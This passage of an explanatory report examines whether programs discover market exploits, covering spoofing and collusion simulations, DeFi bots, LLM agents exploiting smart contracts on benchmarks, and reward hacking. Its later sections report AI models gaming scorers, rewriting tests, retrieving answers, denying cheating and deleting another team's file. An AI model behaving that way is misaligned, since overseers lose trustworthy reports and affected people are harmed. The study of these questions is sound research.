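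Later accounts leave out most of this background. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, report that the program could discover spoofing as long as it could place and cancel limit orders. That condition matters, but so do the ten credulous traders. They also conclude from this and similar studies that spoofing by AI agents "arises often", but its frequency in simulations that researchers built to study spoofing is a poor guide to its frequency elsewhere.

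### Moves that already contain the trick

An earlier study, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), left its trader far less to discover. It represented the trader's progress as a walk across a small grid towards a target level of growth, with an obstacle standing for a contract that was hard to trade. The trader could make one of four honest moves, make a manipulative version of any of them, or do nothing. A manipulative move could shift the obstacle out of the way.

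From one square, the spoofer reached the target in two steps, while an honest trader needed four. From most other squares, an honest move was just as good. When the researchers raised the cost of each manipulative move from 1 to 4.53, as a fine might, only honest moves remained optimal. Making manipulation less reliable was less effective. Some manipulative moves were still optimal even when they shifted the obstacle only one time in ten.

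The researchers gave an algorithm the effect and cost of every move on this grid, and it calculated the best move for each square without trial and error. They also chose a grid on which manipulation could be optimal, and say that it might not be on others. This was reasonable, because they wanted to know which penalties would deter a spoofer. But the algorithm didn't discover manipulation, because "manipulative buy" was already on its list of moves.

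In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas set out to avoid this problem. At each step, their market maker can place a one-unit buy or sell order, place a large one, trade one unit immediately, or do nothing. Spoofing is not one of the available actions. They count it as spoofing when the market maker places a large order and then a limit order on the other side.

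The experimenters based the other traders' reactions on Nasdaq data from April 2023. In Apple shares, orders to buy at the market price arrived almost nine times as often when the order book was heavy with buyers as when it was heavy with sellers. A waiting sell order is therefore more likely to trade when the book is heavy with buyers, and a large enough buy order can create that imbalance.

Suppose a market maker wants to sell one Intel share. In a balanced book, a sell order at the best price has a 2.2 percent chance of trading within a second, so two attempts succeed 4.4 percent of the time. The market maker could instead spend the first second displaying a large buy order as a decoy, then try to sell in a buy-heavy book, where the chance is 5.6 percent. The decoy has about a 2 percent chance of trading, which would leave the market maker with an extra share. For Apple shares, two honest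 attempts succeed 24 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the decoy strategy.

Cartea and colleagues nevertheless found that the best strategy includes spoofing in every stock they examined, provided the market maker doesn't mind holding shares too much. Their formula for the immediate payoff from a buy order helps to explain this:

payoff = p · spread/2 − α · [p · (q + 1)² + (1 − p) · q²]

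Here p is the chance that the order trades, q is the number of shares already held, and α measures the market maker's aversion to holding them. When α is small, buying at the bid to earn half the spread is worthwhile, so the market maker would often place a buy order anyway. The formula is the same for large and small orders because the model lets at most one unit of a large order trade. The only difference is that the large order tilts the book, which makes the next sale easier.

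In the model, the large order has no purpose except to tilt the order book, and the model cancels it automatically before the next step. This built-in action is very nearly "place a large buy order, then cancel it", so the algorithm only has to choose when to use it.

The formula also implies that the market maker would sometimes benefit if the large order traded, because it could then sell the share quickly at a profit. Such an order tilts the book just as a decoy does, but its owner doesn't intend to cancel it before it trades, and the American definition of spoofing requires that intent.

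The main result describes the best strategy in the model, so it applies to any algorithm that finds that strategy. It doesn't cover how long the search would take in a noisy market, and the calculations in the previous section suggest that it could take very long. The data also have a weakness, because real buyers who fill the book may have a good reason to buy. That reason would partly explain why sell orders then trade quickly. A decoy tilts the book without any such reason behind it, so traders might respond to it less.

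### A motive or a megaphone

Other designers gave a simulated trader a reason to manipulate. A financial benchmark is a published figure, such as an average of recent trade prices, that determines what the parties to other contracts owe each other. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) simulated a market where one trader had outside holdings whose value depended on the benchmark. They tested simple manipulative strategies and strategies generated by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to choose actions.

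The manipulator did worse in the market itself but gained more from its outside holdings. For example, a trader who receives $1,000 for each cent the benchmark rises would come out $700 ahead by overpaying $300 for shares to raise it one cent. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019) had already reported the same pattern of gains and losses when every trader, including the manipulator, used a simple strategy without learning.

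The program could still learn better ways to move the benchmark, but the researchers had supplied the idea that moving it was worthwhile. The program was rewarded for holdings that rose with the benchmark, and it raised their value, so it did not game its objective.

The reward explains even more of the "manipulator" program's behavior in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026). It received a bonus for changing its position, as a stand-in for wash trading (trading with oneself to create false activity) and front-running. It chose whether to buy, sell or hold three cryptocurrencies on recorded hourly prices, which did not react to its trades, so it could trade too much but could not manipulate the market.

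In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), a trading program produced two numbers about every 30 seconds. The first set how many shares to buy or sell. The second, between −1 and 1, set the mood of a social media post that a language model then wrote about the stock. Another trader read a sample of posts about once a minute, measured their mood, and bought or sold accordingly.

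The learning program received no explanation of either number, and its only reward was the change in its portfolio's value. Byrd ran it in nine securities on recorded Nasdaq orders, first with its posts switched off and then with them on. Its average profit rose from $533 to $803, about 50 percent, with gains in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the program learned to influence the other trader through its posts.

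The average gain of $270 across the nine securities has a standard error of about $120, so it could be due to chance. The supposed victim lost only about $2.45 more than before. If the posts did earn the program $270, almost all of it came from the recorded orders, whose owners couldn't react. Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of data that the program had trained on.

Even if the effect is real, Byrd had built the mood control, the channel and a reader that treated the messages as true, so the program only had to learn which way to turn the control. But a developer might well connect a trading program to a language model for an innocent reason, and would then supply the same control and channel without noticing.

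### Collusion without a forbidden move

Cartea and colleagues also studied two market makers learning in the same market. When the algorithms learned while trading, they came to coordinate, although nobody had told them to, with one taking advantage of the tilt the other had created. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors reach a result that favours them all without making an agreement. No single order or price is the misconduct, so a designer can't include it as one of the algorithms' available actions.

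When two traders both know that a share is worth more than its price, each can profit by buying it, but their purchases push the price up. In a standard model where the share is worth 1 more than the starting price, each competing trader buys 0.71 units and earns 0.236. If both buy only 0.53, the price rises less and each earns 0.265. But either could then cheat by buying 0.80, which would earn the cheater 0.298 and leave the other with 0.199.

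Holding back is therefore stable only if each trader expects the other to punish cheating, for example by buying aggressively in later rounds. Dou, Goldstein and Ji also studied Q-learning traders in this kind of market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They found that the programs reached collusive profits by learning to punish cheating when prices contained little random noise, and by learning badly when there was more noise.

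For the second route, suppose a large order gains $10 or loses $6 with equal probability, an average gain of $2, while a small order gains $2 or nothing, an average gain of $1. If the first few large orders happen to lose, the program rates them below small ones and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct its mistake. Two programs that learn this way trade too cautiously, and each earns more than it would by competing.

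Tran and Yu (2026) tested directly for punishment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to cheat for a single round, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two markets. Both markets used the same random draws, so any difference came from the cheating.

In Tran and Yu's version of the noisy market, Q-learning traders went 86 percent of the way from competitive trading to a full cartel, but the rival never reacted to cheating, and the trader that cheated kept the gain. A program that optimized only for the current round, so that later punishment could not deter it, held back even more. When Tran and Yu let the programs also learn from what other orders would have earned, the effect disappeared. With little noise, they found some retaliation, but too little to make cheating unprofitable.

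Collusive profits that result from poor learning do not show that a program found an exploit. People didn't supply the strategy, but the programs arrived at it because they stopped searching too soon, and their shared mistake happened to be profitable. A regulator should still worry about the result, since other traders bear the cost.

A small language model reached a similar result in an even simpler way. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B to trade against copies of itself in a market with twice as much noise. In that market, competing traders would each buy 1.41 units per unit of value, and cartel members would each buy 1.06. The model learned to order a quantity equal to the value stated in its prompt, or 1 unit per unit of value, and its profits were as high as a cartel's. Its orders did not depend on its rival, and it traded the same way when alone.

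Punishment did appear in a pricing game, where two firms repeatedly choose prices. When a Q-learning program's rival cut its price, the program cut its own by 1.3 times as much, and the original cut lost money. The language models mostly learned whatever their training partner rewarded:

- Against copies of itself, Qwen3-0.6B learned a fixed markup close to the competitive level.
- Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high. Two copies of the trained model then earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but neither punished a cut.
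- Against a rival that often undercut it, it learned to match the cuts. Two copies earned about the same high profit, and in four of nine training runs their matching made a 10 percent cut unprofitable.

In the last case, nobody had asked for a cartel or rewarded one. The model learned to cope with a cheat, and the same behavior enforced high prices when the model was paired with a copy of itself. However, the experimenters had supplied the cheat, and the enforcement was fragile because price cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable.

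There was also a better strategy against the cheating rival, a costly price war that would have stopped the cheating for ten rounds. The language model could set any price, but it never learned this strategy on its own. In each training run it faced about 40,000 price cuts and responded to only 5 to 23 of them with a price low enough to start the war. When Tran and Yu forced it to start the war in one response in ten, it learned the strategy every time. Q-learning programs, which try every price on their list, found the strategy unaided in 49 of 50 runs, but needed about thirty times as much experience. With only as much experience as the language model had, they found it in one run in 50.

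Experimenters can supply a strategy without listing it as a move, by making sure the program tries it. Byrd's spoofer had only six moves and was bound to try all of them many times. A program with far more freedom may never find a profitable strategy because it hardly ever tries the first step. Tran and Yu trained only small models, and larger ones might explore better. However, untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters also rarely tried the war.

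### Where the experiments fall on the scale

| Experiment | What the designers supplied | What the program worked out | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Manipulative moves, and a grid where they could pay | When to use them | 4 |
| Byrd, spoofing | Credulous traders, a preset bid size, a move for replacing bids | That bids help it sell, and the order of the moves | 4, close to 5 |
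| Cartea and colleagues | Large orders that cancel themselves and always tilt the book | When to place one | 4 |
| Shearer and Rauterberg | Holdings that depend on the benchmark | How to trade so as to move it | 3 or 4 |
| Byrd, sentiment | A mood control, a channel and a believing reader | Which way to turn the control, if the effect is real | 4 |
| Aldridge and colleagues | A bonus for turnover, and prices that never react | When to change its position | None; it could not manipulate |
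| Tsaknaki and colleagues | A reward that favoured buying, and a forced final sale | How much to trade | 3 |
| Mizuta | Trend-following traders | When to buy and when to sell | 5 |
| Q-learning traders in a noisy market | A market where bad luck looks like a bad strategy | Nothing; they gave up on large orders too soon | None |
| Q-learning firms in the pricing game | A list of prices and a rival that also learns | To punish a price cut | 5 |
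| Language model trained against a cheat | The cheating rival | To match cuts, which sometimes enforced high prices | 5, as a by-product |

Mizuta's program is the best example of a machine learning to manipulate a market, because its only moves were to buy, sell or wait. The experimenters supplied similarly little of the strategy in the pricing studies, but those results come from a game with two firms and no order book.

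The scale doesn't measure how easily the victims were fooled. Byrd's imbalance traders, the order flow in Cartea and colleagues' model, and the trader that believed the social media posts each respond to a trick the same way every time. Byrd suggests replacing the trader that believed the posts with a program that learns when to trust what it reads. That program might start ignoring the posts, and the manipulator would then have to find a strategy that its designer hadn't already made easy.

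## Have programs found exploits in live markets where the rules are code?

A stock exchange publishes its rules in prose and keeps the software that applies them private. On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, a market's rules can be a public program called a smart contract. The contract holds users' money and moves it automatically when somebody sends a valid instruction, or transaction. A decentralized exchange is a market where people swap cryptocurrencies through smart contracts. The network records transactions in batches called blocks. On Ethereum, the main network for smart contracts, a new block appeared about every 15 seconds in 2019. The operator who assembled the block, called a miner, chose the order of its transactions and usually put those with the highest fees first. A trader who spotted a bargain therefore had to offer a higher fee than everyone else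 who wanted it.

Anyone can copy these contracts, along with every user's balance, and try out trades on the copy for almost nothing. If programs can find exploits in any market, they should be able to find them here.

### Bots bidding for first place

Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, spent nine months recording how trading bots competed for bargains. In one case from November 2018, somebody offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, apparently by mistake. A conventional exchange would have matched that offer with a seller at once. On this decentralized exchange, traders did the matching themselves, so a bot could buy the tokens for 0.14 ether (Ethereum's currency) and sell them to that buyer for 0.93. The gain was worth $267. Two bots competed for the trade, sending 85 bids in about 13 seconds and raising their fees each time. A bid from the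 fifth second won. The winner paid about $5 in fees, and the loser paid about $1.50 for its failed attempt.

Daian and colleagues found that bots had taken at least $6 million, counting only transactions that combined several trades and couldn't lose in any asset. People had programmed the bots to look for these opportunities, and may have copied the idea from each other. In August 2017 the researchers had published a blog post about the opportunity, after running their own bot, which captured 58 percent of the opportunities it tried for. Rivals soon outcompeted it, and most of the profitable bots in the later data appeared shortly after the post. New exchanges were also opening, so the post may not have been the cause, but the people behind some of these bots probably got the idea from it. That would put those bots at step 1 on the provenance scale, where somebody passes the exploit on.

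Over time, most bots came to raise their bids by 12.5 percent, the smallest increase that the most common Ethereum software would accept, or by slightly more. Daian and colleagues interpret this as movement towards cooperation, since low bids leave more profit for the bots and less for the miners. But an owner who only wanted to pay as little as possible would choose the same setting, and we can't tell from the bids whether a person or a program chose it.

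### Searching through sequences of trades

A program can also look for profitable combinations of moves that nobody has written down. Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2021) built two programs that did this, described in *On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols* (DeFi is short for decentralized finance). They chose 96 moves on three platforms, involving 25 assets, and tested the programs on 150 days of Ethereum's history.

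The first program looked for profitable loops of trades. Suppose 1 ether buys 200 units of token A, each A buys 0.5 of token B, and each B buys 0.0103 ether. The three rates multiply to 1.03, so the loop earns 3 percent. Standard route-finding algorithms add distances rather than multiply rates, so the program gave each swap a length of −log(rate). A profitable loop then has a negative total length, here about −0.03, which the algorithm can detect.

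The program also had to decide how much to trade. Many decentralized exchanges hold reserves of two assets and set the price by a formula that keeps the product of the reserves constant:

x · y = (x + Δx) · (y − Δy)

Here x and y are the reserves, Δx is what the trader pays in and Δy is what the trader gets out. If the reserves are 100 ether and 10,000 tokens, a trader who pays 10 ether gets 909 tokens, ignoring fees. The trader pays an average of 0.011 ether per token, compared with 0.010 for a tiny purchase. A program can calculate this price impact exactly, whereas on a stock exchange it would have to estimate it from noisy trades. The loop-finder increased the size of each trade until the profit stopped growing.

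The second program used a theorem prover, software that works out whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold at once. For a given sequence of moves, it checked whether any amounts would leave the trader with, say, 1 more ether and no less of anything else. The 96 moves allow almost 10¹⁵⁰ sequences, so Zhou and colleagues wrote rules to discard most of them. For example, a sequence had to start by spending ether and end by receiving it, and could not undo a swap immediately after making it. The rules left 600 sequences, which the program searched in an average of 5.4 seconds per block.

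When Zhou and colleagues replayed the results on a local copy of the blockchain, the loop-finder earned about $1.64 million and the theorem prover about $620,000. The theorem prover earned only 43 percent of the revenue it had predicted, because its hand-written models of the contracts were inexact. The replay also didn't account for rivals running the same programs or other traders adapting.

Most of this money came from arbitrage, which isn't an exploit in the sense used here. Exchanges that set prices by formula depend on arbitrage to keep those prices in line with the rest of the market, so their designers want traders to find the loops.

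The better example is an attack on bZx, a platform for trading with borrowed money. In February 2020 a trader used bZx to distort a price on another exchange and profit from it, all in one transaction. The trader made about $477,000, and bZx's lenders lost about $1.7 million. The theorem prover found this attack in the historical data, and also found that the opportunity had existed for 69 days and would have paid almost twice as much a day earlier.

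But the program could find it only after the researchers used their knowledge of the real attack to add two moves to its list, a loan on one platform and a short sale on bZx. They had also written into the model that bZx took its price from the other exchange, although any accurate description of the contract would have included that. The program still had to combine the moves and choose the amounts. This result belongs at step 4, where a machine chooses from options that people wrote.

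### Agents that look for flaws in contracts

A language model can write its own code, so it doesn't need a list of moves. In the tests below, the model worked as an agent, meaning it could run commands, see the results and try again.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, built a test called SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent received a contract's source code, a private copy of the blockchain and a million units of play money, and had an hour to find a vulnerability and write a program that made a profit from it. Ten models, with up to eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million.

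Some of those attacks had appeared in public write-ups before the models' training data ended, so a model might have memorized them. Three models together took $4.6 million from 19 of the 34 contracts that attackers exploited after that point, with two contracts accounting for 92 percent of the sum.

The agents still had an advantage, because every contract in the test contained a flaw. Xiao and colleagues therefore also tried them on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. People had selected these from 9.4 million, keeping only contracts for tokens that had traded recently, had public source code and had at least $1,000 available to trade. Two agents, running on the models Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, each found two new flaws, worth $3,694. In one contract, a function meant only to display an estimate also credited the caller with tokens. The other contract did not check who was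 entitled to collect certain fees.

Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, which left a profit of $218 before wages. The return was poor, but the flaws were real, and four days after the agents found the second one, somebody else used it to take about $1,000. Programs had found unknown exploits in contracts then in use, although Xiao and colleagues ran the exploits only on copies of the blockchain.

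By May 2026 the best agents had improved considerably. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran an updated SCONE-bench in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, with 12 contracts whose exploits became public after every tested model's training data had ended. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues estimate that simulated takings had recently been doubling every 0.7 months. Unlike the perfect score, that estimate depends heavily on how much money a few contracts happened to hold.

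Other tests gave more mixed results. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 117 flaws, mostly from public audit competitions. On its exploit tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent, up from 33.3 percent for GPT-5 about six months earlier. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the dataset and found at least four flaws labelled high severity that nobody could exploit in practice.

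*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) then tested five agent set-ups on 22 real attacks that happened after the models were released. None of the 110 combinations of agent and attack produced a profitable exploit, although the best agent identified 65 percent of the flaws. The agents had no hints, and had to gather information from the blockchain and obtain the tokens they needed. SCONE-bench agents started with plenty of money and had several attempts, which may explain much of the difference. Peng and colleagues concluded that agents could not replace human judgment. Two months later, Mythos Preview's perfect score showed that the best model could complete such attacks, at least under SCONE-bench's easier conditions.

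Hints can greatly improve an agent's results. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment from the original EVMbench work in which human guidance raised an agent's score from 65.2 to 95.7 percent. In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) told agents the type of flaw and which function contained it, then asked them to exploit it. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, scored 43.7 percent across 200 cases, on a scale where 100 percent meant matching the original attacker's profit. It took a simulated $57.4 million at a cost of $2.39 per case. When agents had to find the flaw themselves, the best one identified both its type and its location in 37.5 percent of cases.

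| Test | Cases | What people supplied besides the instruction | Best result | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, 2025 | 405 exploited contracts | Source code, a copy of the blockchain, starting money | 207 exploited by ten models together | $550.1 million |
| SCONE-bench, later attacks only | 34 exploited contracts | The same | 19 exploited by three models together | $4.6 million |
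| Recently deployed contracts | 2,849 with no known flaw | The same, and filters to choose the targets | 2 new flaws | $3,694 |
| SCONE-bench, May 2026 | 12 exploited contracts | A local simulation | 12 exploited by Mythos Preview | $35 million |
| EVMbench | 117 flaws from audits | A clean local blockchain | 71.0 percent on exploit tasks | Not measured |
| Retest of March 2026 | 22 real attacks | A copy of the blockchain from just before each attack | No success in 110 combinations | None |
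| CyberChainBench | 200 exploit cases | The type of flaw and its location | 43.7 percent | $57.4 million |

### Why a program can search here more easily

Ethereum processes transactions one at a time, and the same starting balances and transactions always produce the same result. A researcher can copy the whole market at a chosen moment, test an idea, and know within seconds whether it would have worked. Nobody outside a stock exchange can copy its software and the other traders in this way. Because repeating a test on Ethereum gives the same result, one successful test is enough, whereas the price manipulator in the earlier simulation might have needed 77,000 round trips.

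A trader can also pack many steps into a single transaction, and no one else can act between them. This removes the main weakness of a backtest, which is that it leaves out how other traders would respond. But because almost all the cases in CyberChainBench fit into one transaction, they provide little evidence about tricks such as spoofing, which depend on waiting for people to react.

A failed attempt also costs the trader only the fee, because the network cancels the whole transaction if one step fails. Some platforms offer flash loans, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. Otherwise, the network cancels the loan and everything the borrower did with it. With these loans, the strategies that Zhou and colleagues found needed less than 1 ether of the trader's own money. A stock exchange, by contrast, can bar a firm whose program behaves badly enough.

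Public blockchains have no membership that can be revoked. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) points out that attackers can use deployed contracts freely, and that a contract's owner often can't change its code and may be impossible to contact. Xiao and colleagues found two new flaws, but got no reply from the first contract's developers and found no way to contact the second's. A flaw can therefore remain exploitable long enough for a slow search to find it, as the bZx flaw did for 69 days.

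These differences may help explain why no program is known to have found an exploit on a stock exchange. But the comparison doesn't show that trading firms' programs would have found exploits under better conditions, because the agents of 2026 are far more capable than any program a trading firm was running in 2010.

### Programs that people told to find exploits

Every SCONE-bench agent had instructions to find a flaw and take the money. An agent's success shows that it can do this, but not how often it would if a user had only asked it to invest some ether. A researcher could measure that tendency by giving an agent an ordinary trading task with a flawed contract within reach and counting how often it took the money. None of these benchmarks includes such a test.

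The instruction may have made a large difference. OpenAI reports that agents performed best when their explicit goal was to continue until they had drained the funds. When asked to audit code, they sometimes stopped after finding one flaw. Huang and colleagues ran their main experiments with the models' safety filters disabled where possible, to measure the limit of the models' ability. With the filters on, some models might have refused.

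Ability and tendency are harder to separate in the theorem prover. Its only goal was to end with more ether, whether through arbitrage or an attack on bZx's lenders. Zhou and colleagues note that the bZx trader followed the contracts' rules, but that people in the industry often call such trades hacks. Once the necessary moves were on the list, the program needed no instruction to look for an exploit. A program that only maximizes profit will use any exploit it finds unless something else pays better. A language model can find the same exploit and still decline to use it, so its benchmark score is weaker evidence of what it would do.

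Agents in CyberChainBench exploited the benchmark's scoring without being told to. An early version of the scoring gave 30 percent credit for any code that compiled, and agents collected it by submitting empty contracts. This shows a tendency toward reward hacking, which is different from a tendency to steal from a market.

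## Do present AI systems find unintended strategies by trial and error or by reading the rules?

The agents that submitted empty contracts to CyberChainBench may have worked out that any code that compiled would earn some credit, much as a quant works from a rulebook. Or earlier training may have rewarded so many half-finished programs that the agents submitted something, however useless, out of habit, which would be more like how rewards shaped the behavior of the boat in CoastRunners.

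### Shortcuts found by accident

The boat first appeared in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Google DeepMind explains its circling as a side effect of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding a learner for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. Shaping speeds up learning, but it can change which behaviour scores best. If the boat had gained ten points for moving closer to the finish and lost ten for moving away, a full circle would have earned nothing. Instead, it gained points for each target and never lost any, so it could keep earning them by circling in the lagoon.

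The program found the lagoon by trial and error. Some of the boat's early, mostly random moves happened to hit targets, and training made those moves more likely. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by a nonprofit that tests AI models, the program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant it to be played. It therefore couldn't have known that it was exploiting anything.

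*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells two similar cases from DeepMind's collection. A simulated claw meant to grab a ball hovered in front of it instead, which fooled the human judge. A simulated body meant to learn to walk used a bug in the simulator to slide along. All of these belong at step 5 on the provenance scale, where a machine finds an exploit among open-ended actions.

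Language models can also pick up odd behaviour by accident, without needing to detect that it raises their scores. Rogero describes OpenAI's April 2026 explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned these creatures more often, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train later models.

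In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a simplified boat race into a text game for language models. The prompt showed the track and the available moves but not the goal. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto a rewarding tile and back off, even after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. It averaged only 9.43 points of visible reward, while a Qwen model that drove proper laps averaged 24.07. Çağatan and Zhao call GPT-5-mini's behavior reward hacking, but it was a mistake rather than an exploit because it scored worse than the intended strategy.

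Their training experiments are better evidence. When they trained smaller models on the visible reward, the reward rose without a matching improvement in the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. The models were already able to find a strategy that earned reward when training began, and they settled on it before trying the alternatives. Tran and Yu's language models failed to discover the price war for much the same reason.

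### Shortcuts found by reading

METR's examples from 2025 look very different. In one, METR asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring program had already calculated the correct answer for comparison. o3 wrote code that traced back into the scoring program, found that answer and returned it. The code also disabled the synchronization needed to time it properly, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. A program making random changes would be very unlikely to find this strategy.

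o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, one of METR's collections of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where it could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the code made the scoring easier to bypass and also put the idea in the model's way. But RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading.

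*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, one of which was an empty file. The model opened the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of the missing article. This shortcut also belongs at step 5, but the model found it as people do at step 2, by reading the rules. However, the experimenters' prompt had already told the model that the check was loose.

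Clever solutions are often hard to distinguish from cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by altering the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. If the correct answer to a problem was 2, a test might require 3. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was wrong, so any pass had to be a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the altered tasks based on real software projects, but only 2.9 percent of those based on short programming problems.

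If one test requires that f(2) equal 4 and another that it equal 5, no ordinary function can pass both. Some models cheated by writing functions that tracked how many times they had been called and changed their answer accordingly. Others returned an object defined to equal whatever the test compared it with.

Letting models submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate on contradictory tests only from 33 to 38 percent. Most of the cheating therefore didn't depend on feedback from earlier submissions, although some agents may have run the tests themselves before submitting anything.

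Agents also experiment when they can't read what they need. Rogero cites METR's June 2026 finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. A trader who sends one-share orders to learn how an exchange ranks them does something similar. Rogero also describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark a question came from and searched for the answers online. Anthropic documented two runs in which the model recovered them and sixteen in which it tried and failed.

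### How often agents cheat

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and had all 1,518 runs audited. With the basic prompt, 37.1 percent of successful runs involved cheating, and all but one of the models cheated. They searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the testing system's files. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models and found that all of them cheated on cyber tasks. Most would not admit it when asked.

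Earlier audits had found much less cheating. According to Kouremetis, NIST, the American standards institute, found it in 0.3 percent of its logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. NIST warns that its review may have missed cases, and cheating will make up a smaller share of all logs than of successful runs. A low figure can also reflect a lack of auditing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of the model, reported that the model passed nearly all of Cybench, but Kouremetis notes that this result was not audited for cheating.

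Much of the cheating in such tests may consist of looking up published answers, which is different from finding a gap in the rules. Rogero cites a study by the coding company Cursor, in which an AI auditor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at software tasks. The auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. The nearest equivalent in trading is step 1, where somebody else passes the exploit on.

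The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026. It measures how often agents running on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. Small differences among those seven mean little, because the 4.1 percent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

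Gray Swan also counts behaviour that has little to do with finding loopholes. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using. The deletion was harmful, but the agent didn't need to discover anything to do it.

| Test | What counted as cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, HCAST tasks | Subverting the scoring or the set-up | 0.7 percent of o3's runs |
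| Zhong and colleagues, software projects | Passing a test that contradicts the instructions | 76 percent for GPT-5 |
| Zhong and colleagues, short problems | The same | 2.9 percent for GPT-5 |
| Kouremetis, basic prompt | Looking up or extracting the answer | 37.1 percent of successful runs |
| Gray Swan | Fooling the scorer, defeating the task's purpose or crossing a boundary | 0.8 to 62.8 percent, depending on the model |

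These rates can't be averaged into a single tendency to cheat, since the tests differ in what they forbid and how easy they make cheating. Still, developers presumably used reinforcement learning on all the models that Gray Swan tested, so the wide range in those models' rates suggests that this kind of training doesn't inevitably cause frequent cheating.

### How training turns a shortcut into a habit

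A model can find an exploit by reading, and trial and error can then reinforce it. Suppose that during training a model makes sixteen attempts at a hard programming problem. Fifteen are honest, fail the tests and score 0. In the sixteenth, the model reads the test file and replaces the check with a line that always passes, which scores 1. A common training method compares each attempt with the group's average, here 1/16, and makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely. Only the cheat is above average, so it alone is reinforced. On an easy problem, where the honest attempts also pass, all sixteen score 1 and the cheat gains no advantage.

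*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this process in an arithmetic game. A model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 24, and write the result in one file. A second file contained the test. The model could edit both files, so it could solve the problem, change the target, or make the test accept anything. The researchers rewarded it for passing the test but checked the arithmetic separately.

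Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then trained the other six on 15,599 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. About 1.2 percent of those answers, fewer than 200, were cheats that a routine quality filter had let through because it kept every answer that passed the test. Several of the six now began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one eventually cheated more than 96 percent of the time, though a Llama model of similar size never cheated.

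This is strong evidence that a few examples can matter, because the researchers knew exactly what each model had trained on. It also weakens the claim that reward pressure alone is enough, since six of the eight models had the same incentive and a file they could edit, but only got better at arithmetic.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger models. They compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning on eight kinds of task, including customer service, sales and programming. In every pair, the later model gamed its instructions more often, by 32 to 170 percent. Averaged across models, the rate roughly quadrupled on coding tasks and rose 43 percent on the others. Some of the earlier models may have cheated less only because they couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks.

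Training can leave a model with habits that don't fit a later task. On one METR task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest, although there were none and the task gave it no reason to look for them. METR suspects that o3 learned to look for answers by cheating in training.

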